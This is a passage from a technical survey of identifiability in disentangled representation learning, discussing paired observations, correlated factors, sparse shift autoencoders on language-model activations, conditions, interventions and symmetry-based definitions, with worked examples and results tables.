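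The argument works under a weaker condition than the one stated, because it can combine more than two shared sets. When one of the six factors changes in each pair, five shared sets contain object size, one for each of the other factors that can change. Size is the only factor common to all five, so the corresponding coordinate depends on size alone. The argument works as long as, for any two factors, each sometimes changes while the other stays the same. This condition holds for sparse changes as well as dense ones, but fails if two factors always change together.

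Later work uses conditions of this more general kind. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for every factor, the sets of changed factors that exclude it together include all the others. This is the same condition expressed in terms of changes, though the paper's proof covers only factors that combine linearly. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) shows that if perturbations change non-overlapping blocks of factors, each block is identifiable as a block, so perturbing one factor at a time identifies each factor. If two blocks overlap in a single factor, that factor is identifiable too.

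### Guessing what changed

In practice the number of changes is usually unknown and varies from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues therefore proposed Ada-GVAE, an adaptive version of Hosoya's GVAE that guesses which coordinates are shared. For each pair, training follows these steps:

1. Encode both images. This gives two normal distributions for each coordinate, one per image.
2. For each coordinate i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between its two distributions.
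3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence: τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. Treat every coordinate with δᵢ < τ as shared, and average its two distributions as GVAE does. Leave the other coordinates as they are.
5. Decode both images from the resulting codes, and update the networks to improve the β-VAE objective summed over the two.

A second version, Ada-ML-VAE, multiplies the distributions in step 4, as the ML-VAE does. If k is known, either version can instead combine the d − k coordinates with the smallest divergences.

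A shared coordinate contributes the same value to both reconstructions. If the code spreads a change in size over many coordinates, averaging the shared coordinates removes part of the change and the reconstructions get worse. Training therefore favours codes that concentrate each change in a few coordinates.

But the threshold can misclassify a coordinate. Suppose the divergences of five coordinates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0, and the last two represent factors that changed. The threshold is (0.1 + 3.0)/2 = 1.55, so the method wrongly treats the fourth coordinate as shared. For that coordinate, the decoder receives only the average of the two images' means, so it cannot reproduce the difference in that factor. For the same reason, training on this pair does not directly push the two means apart. The model has to learn the factor from other pairs where it changes alone or by a larger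 amount.

Locatello and colleagues say that the rule always finds the right number of changes if the encoder is already factorised. This holds only if the changes are similar in size. Even if the three unchanged coordinates in the example had divergences of exactly 0, the threshold would be 1.5, which is still above 1.2. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so the rule would then miss any change less than about 71% as large as the largest one in the pair. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee is possible for arbitrary data.

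### Tests on five data sets

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models trained with the six methods of the 2019 experiment. The data sets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB (pictures of toys), Shapes3D and MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. They made each pair by resampling the values of k factors of an image, with k either fixed or chosen at random for each pair. Each factor in these data sets has finitely many possible values, so the theorem does not strictly apply. A resampled factor can also keep its old value by chance, so a pair differs in at most k factors.

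With random k, the median scores on DCI disentanglement were:

| Data set | Best unsupervised method | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Ada-GVAE has the highest median on four of the five data sets, but its code is close to factorised only on Shapes3D. The pairs hardly help on SmallNORB. Locatello and colleagues note that VAEs have trouble reconstructing the images in SmallNORB and MPI3D, whose objects are too detailed or too small. A model that reconstructs poorly is far from the perfect match the theorem requires. A setting of β = 1 worked best in most cases, which suggests the improvement came from the pairs and not from a larger penalty.

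Pairs also made it possible to choose a model without labels, which had not worked in the 2019 experiment. Models with lower reconstruction error after averaging tended to have better factorisation scores, probably because averaging damages a mixed code more than a factorised one. Models chosen by this error were competitive even with unsupervised models chosen using the true labels. Lower error also tended to go with better performance on several later tasks.

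The learned codes scored highest when one factor changed per pair, and scores fell steadily as the number of changed factors, k, grew. With more changes, Ada-GVAE came closer to an ordinary β-VAE. This limits the use of video in practice, because frames far apart in time differ in many ways, while the changes between neighbouring frames may be too small for the encoder to detect.

Annotation helped only when it was complete. When exactly one factor changed, a GVAE trained with labels identifying that factor generally did better than Ada-GVAE. Locatello and colleagues then let a random number of factors change but labelled only one of them. The labels were correct, but the scores fell, most of all on the data sets with many factors. The GVAE averages every coordinate it treats as shared, so only the coordinate of the labelled factor can encode the unlabelled changes. When records list only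 some of the changes, ignoring the records may be better than using them. Locatello and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two methods might do better still, but they did not test one.

### When the factors are correlated

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, as they are in most of the standard data sets, but real factors are often correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of body height and foot length. A tall person with small feet is conceivable, but a collection of photographs will contain few such people.

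Correlation between factors makes the problem of unsupervised learning worse. When the factors are independent, a factorised code is one of many that fit the data perfectly. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are correlated and the model's prior makes the coordinates independent, a factorised code cannot fit perfectly. Suppose that height and foot length, measured in standard deviations from their averages, are jointly normal with correlation 0.8. Their sum has variance 3.6, their difference has variance 0.4, and the two are independent. After rescaling, the sum and the difference fit a standard normal prior exactly. With one coordinate for height and another for foot length, the model would generate too many tall people with small feet, because its prior makes the two independent. Its average log-likelihood would be at least −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats per image below the best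 possible value. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours the code that mixes height and foot length.

Träuble and colleagues tested whether the usual penalties overcome this by training the same six unsupervised methods on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. They scored how strongly each pair of factors shared coordinates. On Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle scored 0.38 when strongly correlated and 0.08 when uncorrelated. The median for the other pairs, under the strong correlation, was 0.09. In many of these models, one coordinate followed the joint change in size and angle, and another followed departures from it, like the sum and difference above. The effect was much smaller on the other data sets. With the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 against a median of 0.13 on dSprites, and 0.20 against 0.16 on MPI3D.

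Scores such as DCI and MIG, which average over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own.

The mixed codes still contained the information about both factors. One model that Träuble and colleagues examined closely could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and the codes for these combinations continued the regular grid formed by the training images. A few labels can therefore undo the mixing after training. With 100 images labelled for size and angle, a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the true values reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. This linear correction can fail when a factor has no natural order, such as colour, or when the mixing extends beyond two coordinates.

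Pairs can prevent the mixing in the first place. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on Shapes3D with pairs that differed in one factor. When that factor was one of the two correlated ones, they drew its new value from those that usually occur with the other factor's value, so the pairs respected the correlation and the change was typically small. The codes were consistently better than the unsupervised ones, and many reached a perfect DCI score even with strong correlations. The result about likelihood concerns single images, so it does not rule this out. In a pair that differs only in size, both coordinates of the sum-and-difference code change, and the method removes one of those changes by averaging that coordinate across the two images.

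These pairs still contain a good deal of information. Each pair holds all but one factor exactly constant, and the algorithm was given the fact that one factor had changed. Photographs of a growing child would not isolate height from foot length in this way, because the two change together. If they always do, no number of pairs can separate them.

### Pairs of texts

Joshi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions in these activations that correspond to concepts, such as the language of the text. Steering, which means adding such a direction to the activations, should change only that concept in the model's output. A popular way to find directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which encodes each list of activations using only a few of many coordinates.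 It needs no labels but has no guarantee of identifiability, so its directions may mix concepts.

The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) of Joshi and colleagues encodes the difference between the activations of two texts. In their example, one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic one. The descriptions differ in three concepts and agree on shape and object. The SSAE does not need to know this, but it has to reconstruct the difference from as few coordinates as possible. Its guarantee rests on four assumptions:

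- Activations are a linear function of the concepts, so a change in a concept always adds the same direction, scaled by the size of the change.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more such concepts than there are numbers in the activations, typically about a thousand.
- The changes across all pairs are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
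- Any concept can stay the same while any other changes, and the sizes of simultaneous changes follow a continuous distribution, with no exact relation between them.

The first three assumptions identify the changes only up to an invertible linear mixture, which still allows the rotated code. Sparsity removes the mixture, because rotation increases the average number of nonzero coordinates. If only one of two concepts changes, the true code has one nonzero coordinate and a 45-degree rotation of it has two. If both change, the true code has two, and the rotated code can have fewer only if the changes are equal in size, which has probability zero when changes are continuous. Joshi and colleagues prove that a model recovers the changes up to order and scale if it reconstructs the differences as well as possible and uses, on average, no more nonzero coordinates than there are changed concepts.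 This can hold even when most concepts change in each pair, for example when two of three change, as long as all three combinations occur.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Their main score is the average correlation between each concept and its matching coordinate, which is 1 for a perfect code. They compared the SSAE with four sparse autoencoders and with a linear probe, a predictor trained on concept labels:

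| Data | SSAE | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words, two concepts that may both change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
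| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's clearest advantage is on the correlated word pairs, where it beats even the probe with labels. This agrees with what Träuble and colleagues found for images. On all four real-text datasets, the SSAE does worse than the probe, and its advantage over the best SAE is small. Its score on the biographies varied by about 0.21 between runs.

Steering directions from the SSAE also transferred better. Joshi and colleagues learned a direction from English to French on words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. It still moved the activations towards the French words, whereas directions from the SAEs did no better than simple baselines. Better recovery of the concepts generally went with more accurate steering, but when the SSAE had more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the correlation score fell substantially while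 steering accuracy rose. The theory assumes that the number of coordinates equals the number of varying concepts, but in the main experiments the SSAE had as many coordinates as the activations had dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real texts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that suitable pairs are easy to obtain, for example by pairing sentences from Wikipedia or sampling any two prompts from a data set. Their experiments used existing collections of contrasting texts, so they do not establish this. Two unrelated sentences may differ in far more than a thousand concepts, in which case the assumption of linear independence fails.

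Even a perfect SSAE leaves its directions unlabelled. Joshi and colleagues suggest identifying each one by adding it and reading what the language model writes. When they steered Gemma towards female pronouns, they instead used the gender labels in the biographies to find the right direction.

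## What can time, changing conditions and interventions supply?

Pairs help because the two observations agree in some factors. Many collections contain no such pairs but do record the time, place or action behind each observation. An archive of coloured shapes, for example, might list which factory made each shape. If the shapes' sizes and colours vary more at some factories than at others, this record can take the place of pairs.

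### Observed conditions

Suppose that size and colour are independent at two factories. Colour has variance 1 at both, while size has variance 1 at factory A and 4 at factory B. Rotating size and colour by 45 degrees gives a code whose coordinates are independent at factory A. At factory B, the covariance of the coordinates is half the variance of colour minus half the variance of size, or (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Each coordinate has variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A model whose coordinates must be independent at both factories therefore cannot use this code.

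Some differences between factories do not help. If both variances at factory B were 4, the covariance of the rotated coordinates would be 0 again. It would also be 0 if only the average size differed, because the rotated coordinates would have new means but remain independent.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used time as the condition. In brain recordings and natural video, the variance of the underlying signals often changes over time. Time-contrastive learning exploits this in four steps:

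1. Cut the recording into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every moment with the number of its segment.
3. Train a network to tell from a single moment which segment it belongs to.
4. Discard the classification layer and apply linear ICA to the outputs of the last hidden layer.

A perfect classifier has to compute log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), which compares how probable an observation x is in segment τ with how probable it is in the first segment. If the factors are independent and normal with mean 0, this difference is a constant plus a weighted sum of the squared factors, with weights that depend on the segment. The classification layer can only form weighted sums of the hidden outputs, so the hidden outputs must themselves be weighted sums of the squared factors, up to constants. Linear ICA can separate the squared factors because the square of a normal variable is not normal.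 Squaring removes the sign of each factor. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data still determine the signs, up to one overall flip per factor, but warn that the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to carry out.

They tested the method on 20 simulated signals that were mixed by a neural network and whose scale changed at random every 512 time points. The trained classifier was more accurate than one with untrained features, but its accuracy fell as the mixing network gained layers. Because the theorem assumes an optimal classifier, this drop makes its guarantee less relevant for strongly nonlinear mixtures.

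Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to VAEs. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on an observed variable u:

p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) · p(z₂|u) · … · p(z_d|u).

The variable u can be a time index, a previous observation, a class label (even a noisy one) or almost anything else observed along with x. A second network computes the mean and variance of each coordinate from u, and training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary VAE. If the variances change enough, a perfect fit recovers the factors up to order and a rescaling of each, but if only the means change, it may recover them only up to a linear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that no prior without such a variable can identify the factors, although restrictions on the decoder can sometimes make them identifiable without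 it.

### How many conditions are enough?

A normal factor has a mean and a variance, so d normal factors have 2d numbers that can differ between conditions. The guarantee requires 2d independent comparisons, each between the same baseline condition and a different one. That takes at least 2d + 1 conditions, or 11 for five factors.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, prove a version of this result that explains the number of conditions required. Replacing the true factors with another code multiplies the probability density by a term that depends on the observation but not on the condition. Subtracting the baseline's log-density from that of every other condition removes this term. If the learned coordinates are independent in every condition, each comparison then gives one equation for each pair of coordinates. The equations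 for a pair share 2d unknowns, two for each true factor, which describe how that factor depends on both coordinates jointly. If 2d of these equations are independent, all the unknowns must be 0, so no factor depends on more than one coordinate.

Two factories were enough to rule out a single rotation, but ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires more conditions. Additional conditions don't help if they repeat the same changes, as when the variances of size and colour always grow in proportion. Fewer conditions are needed when fewer properties of the factors' distributions change. If only the variances differ between segments, as in the simplest case of time-contrastive learning, d + 1 segments can be enough for d factors, so six can be enough for five.

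Two assumptions are easy to violate in practice. The factors have to be independent within each condition, though they may be correlated overall. Recording each person's age would account for some of the correlation between height and foot length, but tall adults still have longer feet than short ones. The decoder also has to be the same in every condition. If each factory photographs its shapes with a different camera, a model may attribute the difference between the cameras to the shapes.

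Li and colleagues tested their method on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, using the kind of picture as the observed condition. There are four kinds, including clip art and photographs. The method recognised objects in a new kind of picture with an average accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 77.9% for the best competitor. But four conditions meet the required number for only one normally distributed factor, so the improvement is not evidence that the method identified the factors.

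### Sparse change over time

The order of observations is informative even if the conditions never change. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and Sharma (2020) found that objects in natural films usually change only slightly from frame to frame but occasionally jump. They proved that a model with a matching prior on the change between neighbouring frames recovers the factors up to order and sign. Their method is called SlowVAE.

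The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, shows why such a prior helps. It penalises the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. When a shape grows by 1 and keeps its colour, the penalty is 1 for the factorised code and 1.41 for the rotated code, whose coordinates change by (0.71, −0.71). A normal prior would penalise the sum of the squared changes, which is 1 for both codes, so it would not favour either.

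On a single step, the wrong code can have the lower penalty. If size and colour both increase by 1, the factorised code has a penalty of 2, while the rotated code changes by (1.41, 0) and has a penalty of only 1.41. Averaged over independent Laplace-distributed changes of scale 1, however, the penalty per step is 2 for the factorised code and 2.12 for the rotated code. The difference is only 6%, so a model must fit the changes closely to benefit from it.

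Ada-GVAE learns from unannotated pairs and assumes that some factors stay exactly the same within each pair. Under a sparse prior, every factor may drift in every frame, which suits video better. The argument for this prior depends on the factors jumping independently, and in real scenes they often do not. For example, a car driving towards the camera grows larger and moves down the image at the same time.

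To test methods under more realistic motion, Klindt and colleagues built two data sets, Natural Sprites and KITTI Masks, from movements measured in natural scenes. They report that existing methods had unexpected difficulties as the data became more natural.

### Actions and interventions

An intervention changes how one or more factors arise and leaves the rest of the system alone. If a dimmer controls a lamp's brightness, a hard intervention sets the brightness regardless of the dimmer, while a soft intervention changes how the brightness responds to the dimmer. Methods based on interventions can therefore handle factors that influence one another, which iVAE cannot do within a single condition.

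An intervention can exclude the rotated code. Suppose size and colour are independent standard normal variables, and an intervention raises the average size to 2. The log-density of the factors then changes by 2z₁ − 2, where z₁ is the size. The gradient of this change, which lists its slope along each coordinate, is (2, 0) in the factorised code and (1.41, −1.41) in the rotated code. If we assume that the intervention affects a single factor, only the factorised code fits. This added assumption allows a shift in the mean to separate the factors, which it could not do when the two factories served only as conditions.

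Several methods from before 2025 use this assumption in some form. Lachapelle and colleagues call it mechanism sparsity: each action affects few factors, and each factor depends on few others. CITRIS (2022), by Lippe and colleagues, learns from sequences with a record of which factors the interventions targeted. Their later method BISCUIT (2023) uses binary interactions, such as a robot either touching an object or not. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) work with pairs of observations from before and after an intervention with an unknown target. (Actions that are reversible and can follow one another in any order may also form a symmetry group, which leads to a different definition of a factorised code.)

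In *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested interventions on images of a simulated robot arm with six moving joints. Two cameras recorded every pose. For each of 10,000 starting poses, they intervened twice on each joint, each time drawing a new angle for that joint from a shifted distribution and keeping the other angles constant.

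An autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct their input, first compressed the images. For each joint, a classifier then learned to distinguish images from that joint's two interventions. The slope of the classifier's output estimates the gradient of the difference between the two interventions' log-densities. A second autoencoder learned a code in which each of these gradients involved only one coordinate.

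Acartürk and colleagues compared the result with RoboPEPP, a method that learns from images labelled with the joint angles. Errors are mean squared errors in squared radians:

| Joint | Correlation with true angle | Error, interventions | Error, RoboPEPP with 5% of labels | Error, RoboPEPP with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
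| 3 | 0.63 | 0.217 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.011 |

On joints 1, 2, 4 and 6, the method comes close to RoboPEPP with about 6,500 labelled poses. On joint 3, the method's typical error is √0.217 = 0.47 radians, or 27 degrees, and its estimate accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the angle. Acartürk and colleagues attribute the weak results on joints 3 and 5 to the classifiers, which had more trouble distinguishing the two interventions on these joints. With full labelling, all the errors are far lower.

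The interventions contributed most of what the method learned. In a separate test on joint 4, the correlation stayed below 0.15 when the second autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct its input, and rose above 0.9 with the penalty based on interventions. The method also worked when the joints influenced one another. Correlations rose on four joints and fell on joints 2 and 6.

The method uses no angle labels in training, but it uses a record of which images came from which intervention. Acartürk and colleagues also used 1,000 labelled poses to convert the coordinates into angles before measuring the errors. Reducing this number to 100 made little difference. They mention a separate second autoencoder for each joint, so the results may not come from a single code for all six joints.

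### Interventions that affect several factors

A motor command rarely moves one joint and nothing else. Acartürk and colleagues therefore also asked what interventions guarantee when each may affect several factors. The answer is block identifiability: a perfect fit recovers a set of factors as a unit, without separating the factors inside it. The block consists of all the factors that at least one intervention affects. Their theorem has four main conditions:

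- The encoder and decoder reconstruct every image perfectly, and the number of factors is known.
- Samples within each environment are independent.
- The block contains every factor that directly influences a member of the block. If the interventions change a lamp and the lamp depends on a dimmer, the dimmer must be in the block too.
- The gradients from all the interventions together span the block, which takes at least as many interventions as the block has factors.

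A model that confines all the gradients to the right number of coordinates then has a block that depends only on the affected factors and determines them. The other coordinates may still contain information about these factors.

Acartürk and colleagues tested the idea on videos that violate most of these conditions. They made six sets of 4,000 short videos, each set with a different target joint. A controller moved the target joint by at least 0.5 radians and was meant to move the others by less than 0.05. They had no separate set of videos without interventions, so the classifiers compared the first half of each video with the second, which the theorem does not cover. The second autoencoder had up to 32 coordinates, and a penalty pushed the gradients into the first six.

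They then measured how much of the variation in the joint angles a predictor could explain from those six coordinates and from the whole code:

| Coordinates in the code | Penalty weight | Explained by the chosen six | Explained by the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The penalty concentrates most of the available information in the chosen coordinates but makes the code as a whole somewhat worse. The results were almost the same when each set of videos had two target joints. But the six joints were the only things that varied in the videos, so the block contained every factor, and the test could not show whether the method keeps other factors, such as lighting, out of the block. Separating the joints from those other factors would be the main benefit for a robot in a real room. The results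 also come from a single random seed.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation makes altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training an encoder to give the original and the copy the same code removes from the code whatever the alteration changes. As with GroupVAE, giving every image the same code would satisfy this requirement, so training must also reward codes that differ between unrelated images.

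According to Acartürk and colleagues, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that this approach can identify the content as a block if the alterations preserve the content and vary the style enough. This holds even if the content influences the style. For the coloured shapes, altering only the colour would isolate size and position together but would not separate them.

An altered copy and its original are matched on content. As with any pairs matched this way, the style code can still mix style with content.

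Augmentation takes little effort because a program makes the pairs, but whoever chooses the alterations also decides what counts as content. If the alterations change colour, the content block leaves colour out and is useless for sorting fruit by ripeness. A program can't easily change the age of a person in a photograph, so age ends up in the content block even if nobody wants it there.

### What if the assumed structure is wrong?

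Some identifiability proofs divide each observation into three parts and assume that the factors account for all dependence between the parts. Li and colleagues studied one way this assumption can fail. In a chest X-ray, for example, the factor of interest might be the state of a tumour, but how deeply the patient breathed in also affects several regions of the image. Those regions therefore remain dependent even among patients with the same tumour state.

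Li and colleagues' proof represents the distribution of the data as an operator, a generalisation of a matrix, whose spectral values (the counterpart of eigenvalues) distinguish states of the factors. The unexplained dependence shifts these values. If the shift is less than half the smallest gap between them, the values remain distinct and a perfect fit recovers the factors together, up to an invertible transformation. Separating the factors requires further assumptions, for example that they are independent and that each affects a distinctive set of the observed variables. When the shift is larger, Li and colleagues can only bound the error in recovering the factors together, and they have no such bound for individual factors.

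They tested their method on simulated data in which noise shared by all three parts violated the usual assumption. The comparison method, IndVAE, assumes that no such dependence exists. The scores are average correlations between the true factors and the matching coordinates:

| Number of factors | IndVAE | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

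Modelling the shared noise helps at every size, but both methods get worse as factors are added. The result also depends on the weight of the penalty that encourages each factor to affect few variables. With three factors, the correlation was 0.87 at the best weight, 0.70 at a weight 100 times smaller and 0.68 at a weight 10 times larger. In simulations, researchers can find the best weight by comparing the results with the true factors, but in real data those factors are unknown.

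Li and colleagues' method also scored higher than iVAE, which relies on recorded conditions, and SlowVAE, which relies on time order. But according to the paper, the simulated observations were independent draws with neither, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of conditions or time.

On MSMT17, a collection of photographs of 4,101 people, a classifier that used the learned code identified 96.2% of the people correctly, compared with 93.1% for IndVAE. The classifier learned from identity labels, and the features came from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions. A code can support accurate identification without separating identity from pose or clothing, so the test measures how useful the code is, not whether it is factorised.

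The guarantees for each signal are as follows:

| Signal | Main requirements | What a perfect fit recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed conditions | Factors independent within each condition; the same decoder throughout; at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different conditions for d normal factors | Each factor, up to order and rescaling |
| Sparse change over time | Mostly small changes with occasional jumps, and a prior that matches them | Each factor, up to order and sign |
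| Interventions on one factor at a time | Two sufficiently different hard interventions per factor | Each factor, up to order and rescaling |
| Interventions on several factors | Gradients that span the block; every direct cause of a factor in the block also in the block | The affected factors as a block |
| Data augmentation | Alterations that preserve the content and vary the style enough | The content as a block |

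## What does it mean to factorise a representation by symmetries?

Guarantees based on pairs, conditions or interventions rely on a predefined list of factors, which can be arbitrary. The position of a ball on a board might count as one factor or as two, with either horizontal and vertical axes or diagonal ones. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed starting from the ways the world can change. Their definition replaces the list of factors with a symmetry group, and each component of the group replaces a factor.

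### The definition

Suppose the symmetry group G is a direct product of component groups G₁, …, Gₙ and acts on the states of the world. Let f be the function that takes each state, by way of its image, to a code. The code is factorised with respect to this decomposition if three conditions hold:

1. The group also acts on the codes, so there is a rule for what each transformation g does to each code.
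2. The function f is equivariant: f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every transformation g and every state w.
3. The code splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each component group, and each component group changes only its own part.

With two component groups, the third condition means that

(g₁, g₂) · (z₁, z₂) = (g₁ · z₁, g₂ · z₂).

If every state has a different code, we can meet the first two conditions simply by defining g · f(w) as f(g · w), so the split is the demanding part of the definition.

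A part can have any number of coordinates, and the rule can be any function. The linear version is stricter because each transformation has to multiply its part of the code by a matrix. The matrix for the whole code then has one block for each component group and zeros everywhere else. Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent with such a code could learn to predict the effects of its actions much more efficiently.

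### A ball on a wrapped grid

Consider a ball on a grid of 10 columns and 10 rows, both numbered from 0 to 9. The edges wrap round, so a step right from column 9 takes the ball to column 0. The horizontal shifts form one component group and the vertical shifts another. A linear code can place the column x and the row y on separate circles:

f(x, y) = (cos 36x°, sin 36x°, cos 36y°, sin 36y°).

A step right turns the first circle by 36 degrees and leaves the second alone. Its matrix is

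```
cos 36°   −sin 36°   0   0
sin 36°    cos 36°   0   0
   0          0      1   0
   0          0      0   1
```

A ball in column 2 and row 5 has the code (0.31, 0.95, −1, 0). Multiplying by the matrix gives (−0.31, 0.95, −1, 0), which is the code for column 3 and row 5, as equivariance requires. The same matrix handles the wrap-round, because in column 9 the first angle is 324 degrees and another step brings it to 360 degrees, which is the same as 0. Higgins and colleagues used a similar grid in which the object's colour also cycles, which adds a third circle and brings the code to six numbers.

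Two numbers, x and y, are enough to describe where the ball is. They satisfy the general definition if a step right adds 1 to x, except that 9 becomes 0. But no matrix can carry out this rule. If a single number z encoded the column, a step right would have to multiply it by some number a. Ten steps bring the ball back to where it started, so a¹⁰z = z. If z is not 0, a must be 1 or −1. With a = 1, every column has the same code, and with a = −1, the code only distinguishes odd columns from even ones. For matrices to work, each axis therefore needs at least two numbers, or four in total.

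In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) state the stronger theorem that a factorised linear code with two numbers must be constant in a wrapped world like this one. Their proof omits the case a = −1, which allows the odd–even code as a counterexample on a grid with an even number of columns. But this code does not determine the ball's position, so four numbers are still needed.

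A code can satisfy this definition perfectly and still score badly on the usual metrics. If all positions are equally common, the column has 3.32 bits of uncertainty. The cosine alone gives 2.52 bits of information about the column, and the sine alone gives 2.32. The MIG is high when each factor is encoded in a single coordinate, so here it is only (2.52 − 2.32)/3.32 = 0.06.

### Choosing the decomposition

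The definition does not determine which component groups to use. The same group can have several decompositions, and Higgins and colleagues assume that someone supplies a useful one.

Diagonal steps (one right and one up) and vertical steps together produce every shift of the ball, and they also generate a direct product. The matching code is (x, y − x), with the difference wrapped to lie between 0 and 9. A ball in column 2 and row 5 has the code (2, 3). A diagonal step changes it to (3, 3), and a vertical step changes it to (2, 4). Each component group affects only one coordinate, so the code meets the definition of factorised with respect to diagonal and vertical steps. It is not factorised with respect to horizontal and vertical steps, because a step right changes both coordinates, from (2, 3) to (3, 2). The same construction can mix colour with position.

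A decomposition can also be finer than anyone wants. The ten horizontal shifts split into a group of two and a group of five. Moving the ball five columns changes whether its column is odd or even but not the remainder when the column number is divided by 5. Moving it six columns does the opposite. A code with separate parts for the two properties would be factorised, though few people would think of either as a factor. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate such a split with a cycle of four, which does not actually work. In a product of two groups of two, doing any transformation twice undoes it, whereas a single step round a cycle of four takes four repetitions.)

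Higgins and colleagues call a decomposition that fits the structure of the world "natural" and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting. Gravity, for example, makes vertical movement different from horizontal. They leave discovering the decomposition, and learning unknown groups in general, to other work.

### What still images leave open

Even with the right decomposition, a learner has to find out what each transformation does. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that it cannot learn this from still images. In their example, an agent changes its colour by moving along a cycle, which runs red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds have the same states and the same symmetry group, and a learner that has seen only unordered pictures cannot tell whether green or blue comes after red.

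The general theorem is that if any code and its rule for the transformations are equivariant in one world, there are other worlds with the same states, group and possible pictures in which they are not. The proof constructs these worlds by shuffling the order of the values along an axis. Its formula gives five alternatives for three colours, but there is only one, because three colours have only two cyclic orders. One alternative is enough for the argument, and the number grows quickly as colours are added. Ten colours have 362,880 cyclic orders.

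With three colours, only the rule is in doubt. If the encoder places the colours at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, reversing the rotation makes the code correct for the other world. With four colours, the encoder itself can be wrong. Suppose it places red, green, blue and yellow at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but the true order is red, blue, green, yellow. No linear rule fits this encoder, because red and blue are opposite each other on the circle. A matrix that takes red to blue must therefore also take blue to red, but it should take blue to green.

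Shuffling the colours doesn't mix colour with any other factor, so the worlds in the proof don't call the separation of factors into question. But the same reasoning can be extended to the separation. If the command "right" moved the ball diagonally in the grid, the hundred possible pictures would be the same, but the code that fits the commands would be (x, y − x) instead of (x, y).

A model may still learn the right factors because images of neighbouring positions look alike. Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the β-VAE, on still images of their coloured grid. It learned one coordinate each for column, row and colour, up to scale, but not that the first and last columns are neighbours.

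### Forward-VAE

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues propose training on transitions as a remedy. Each training example consists of an observation, the agent's action and the next observation. This works if the available actions correspond to symmetries, as steps in a wrapped world do.

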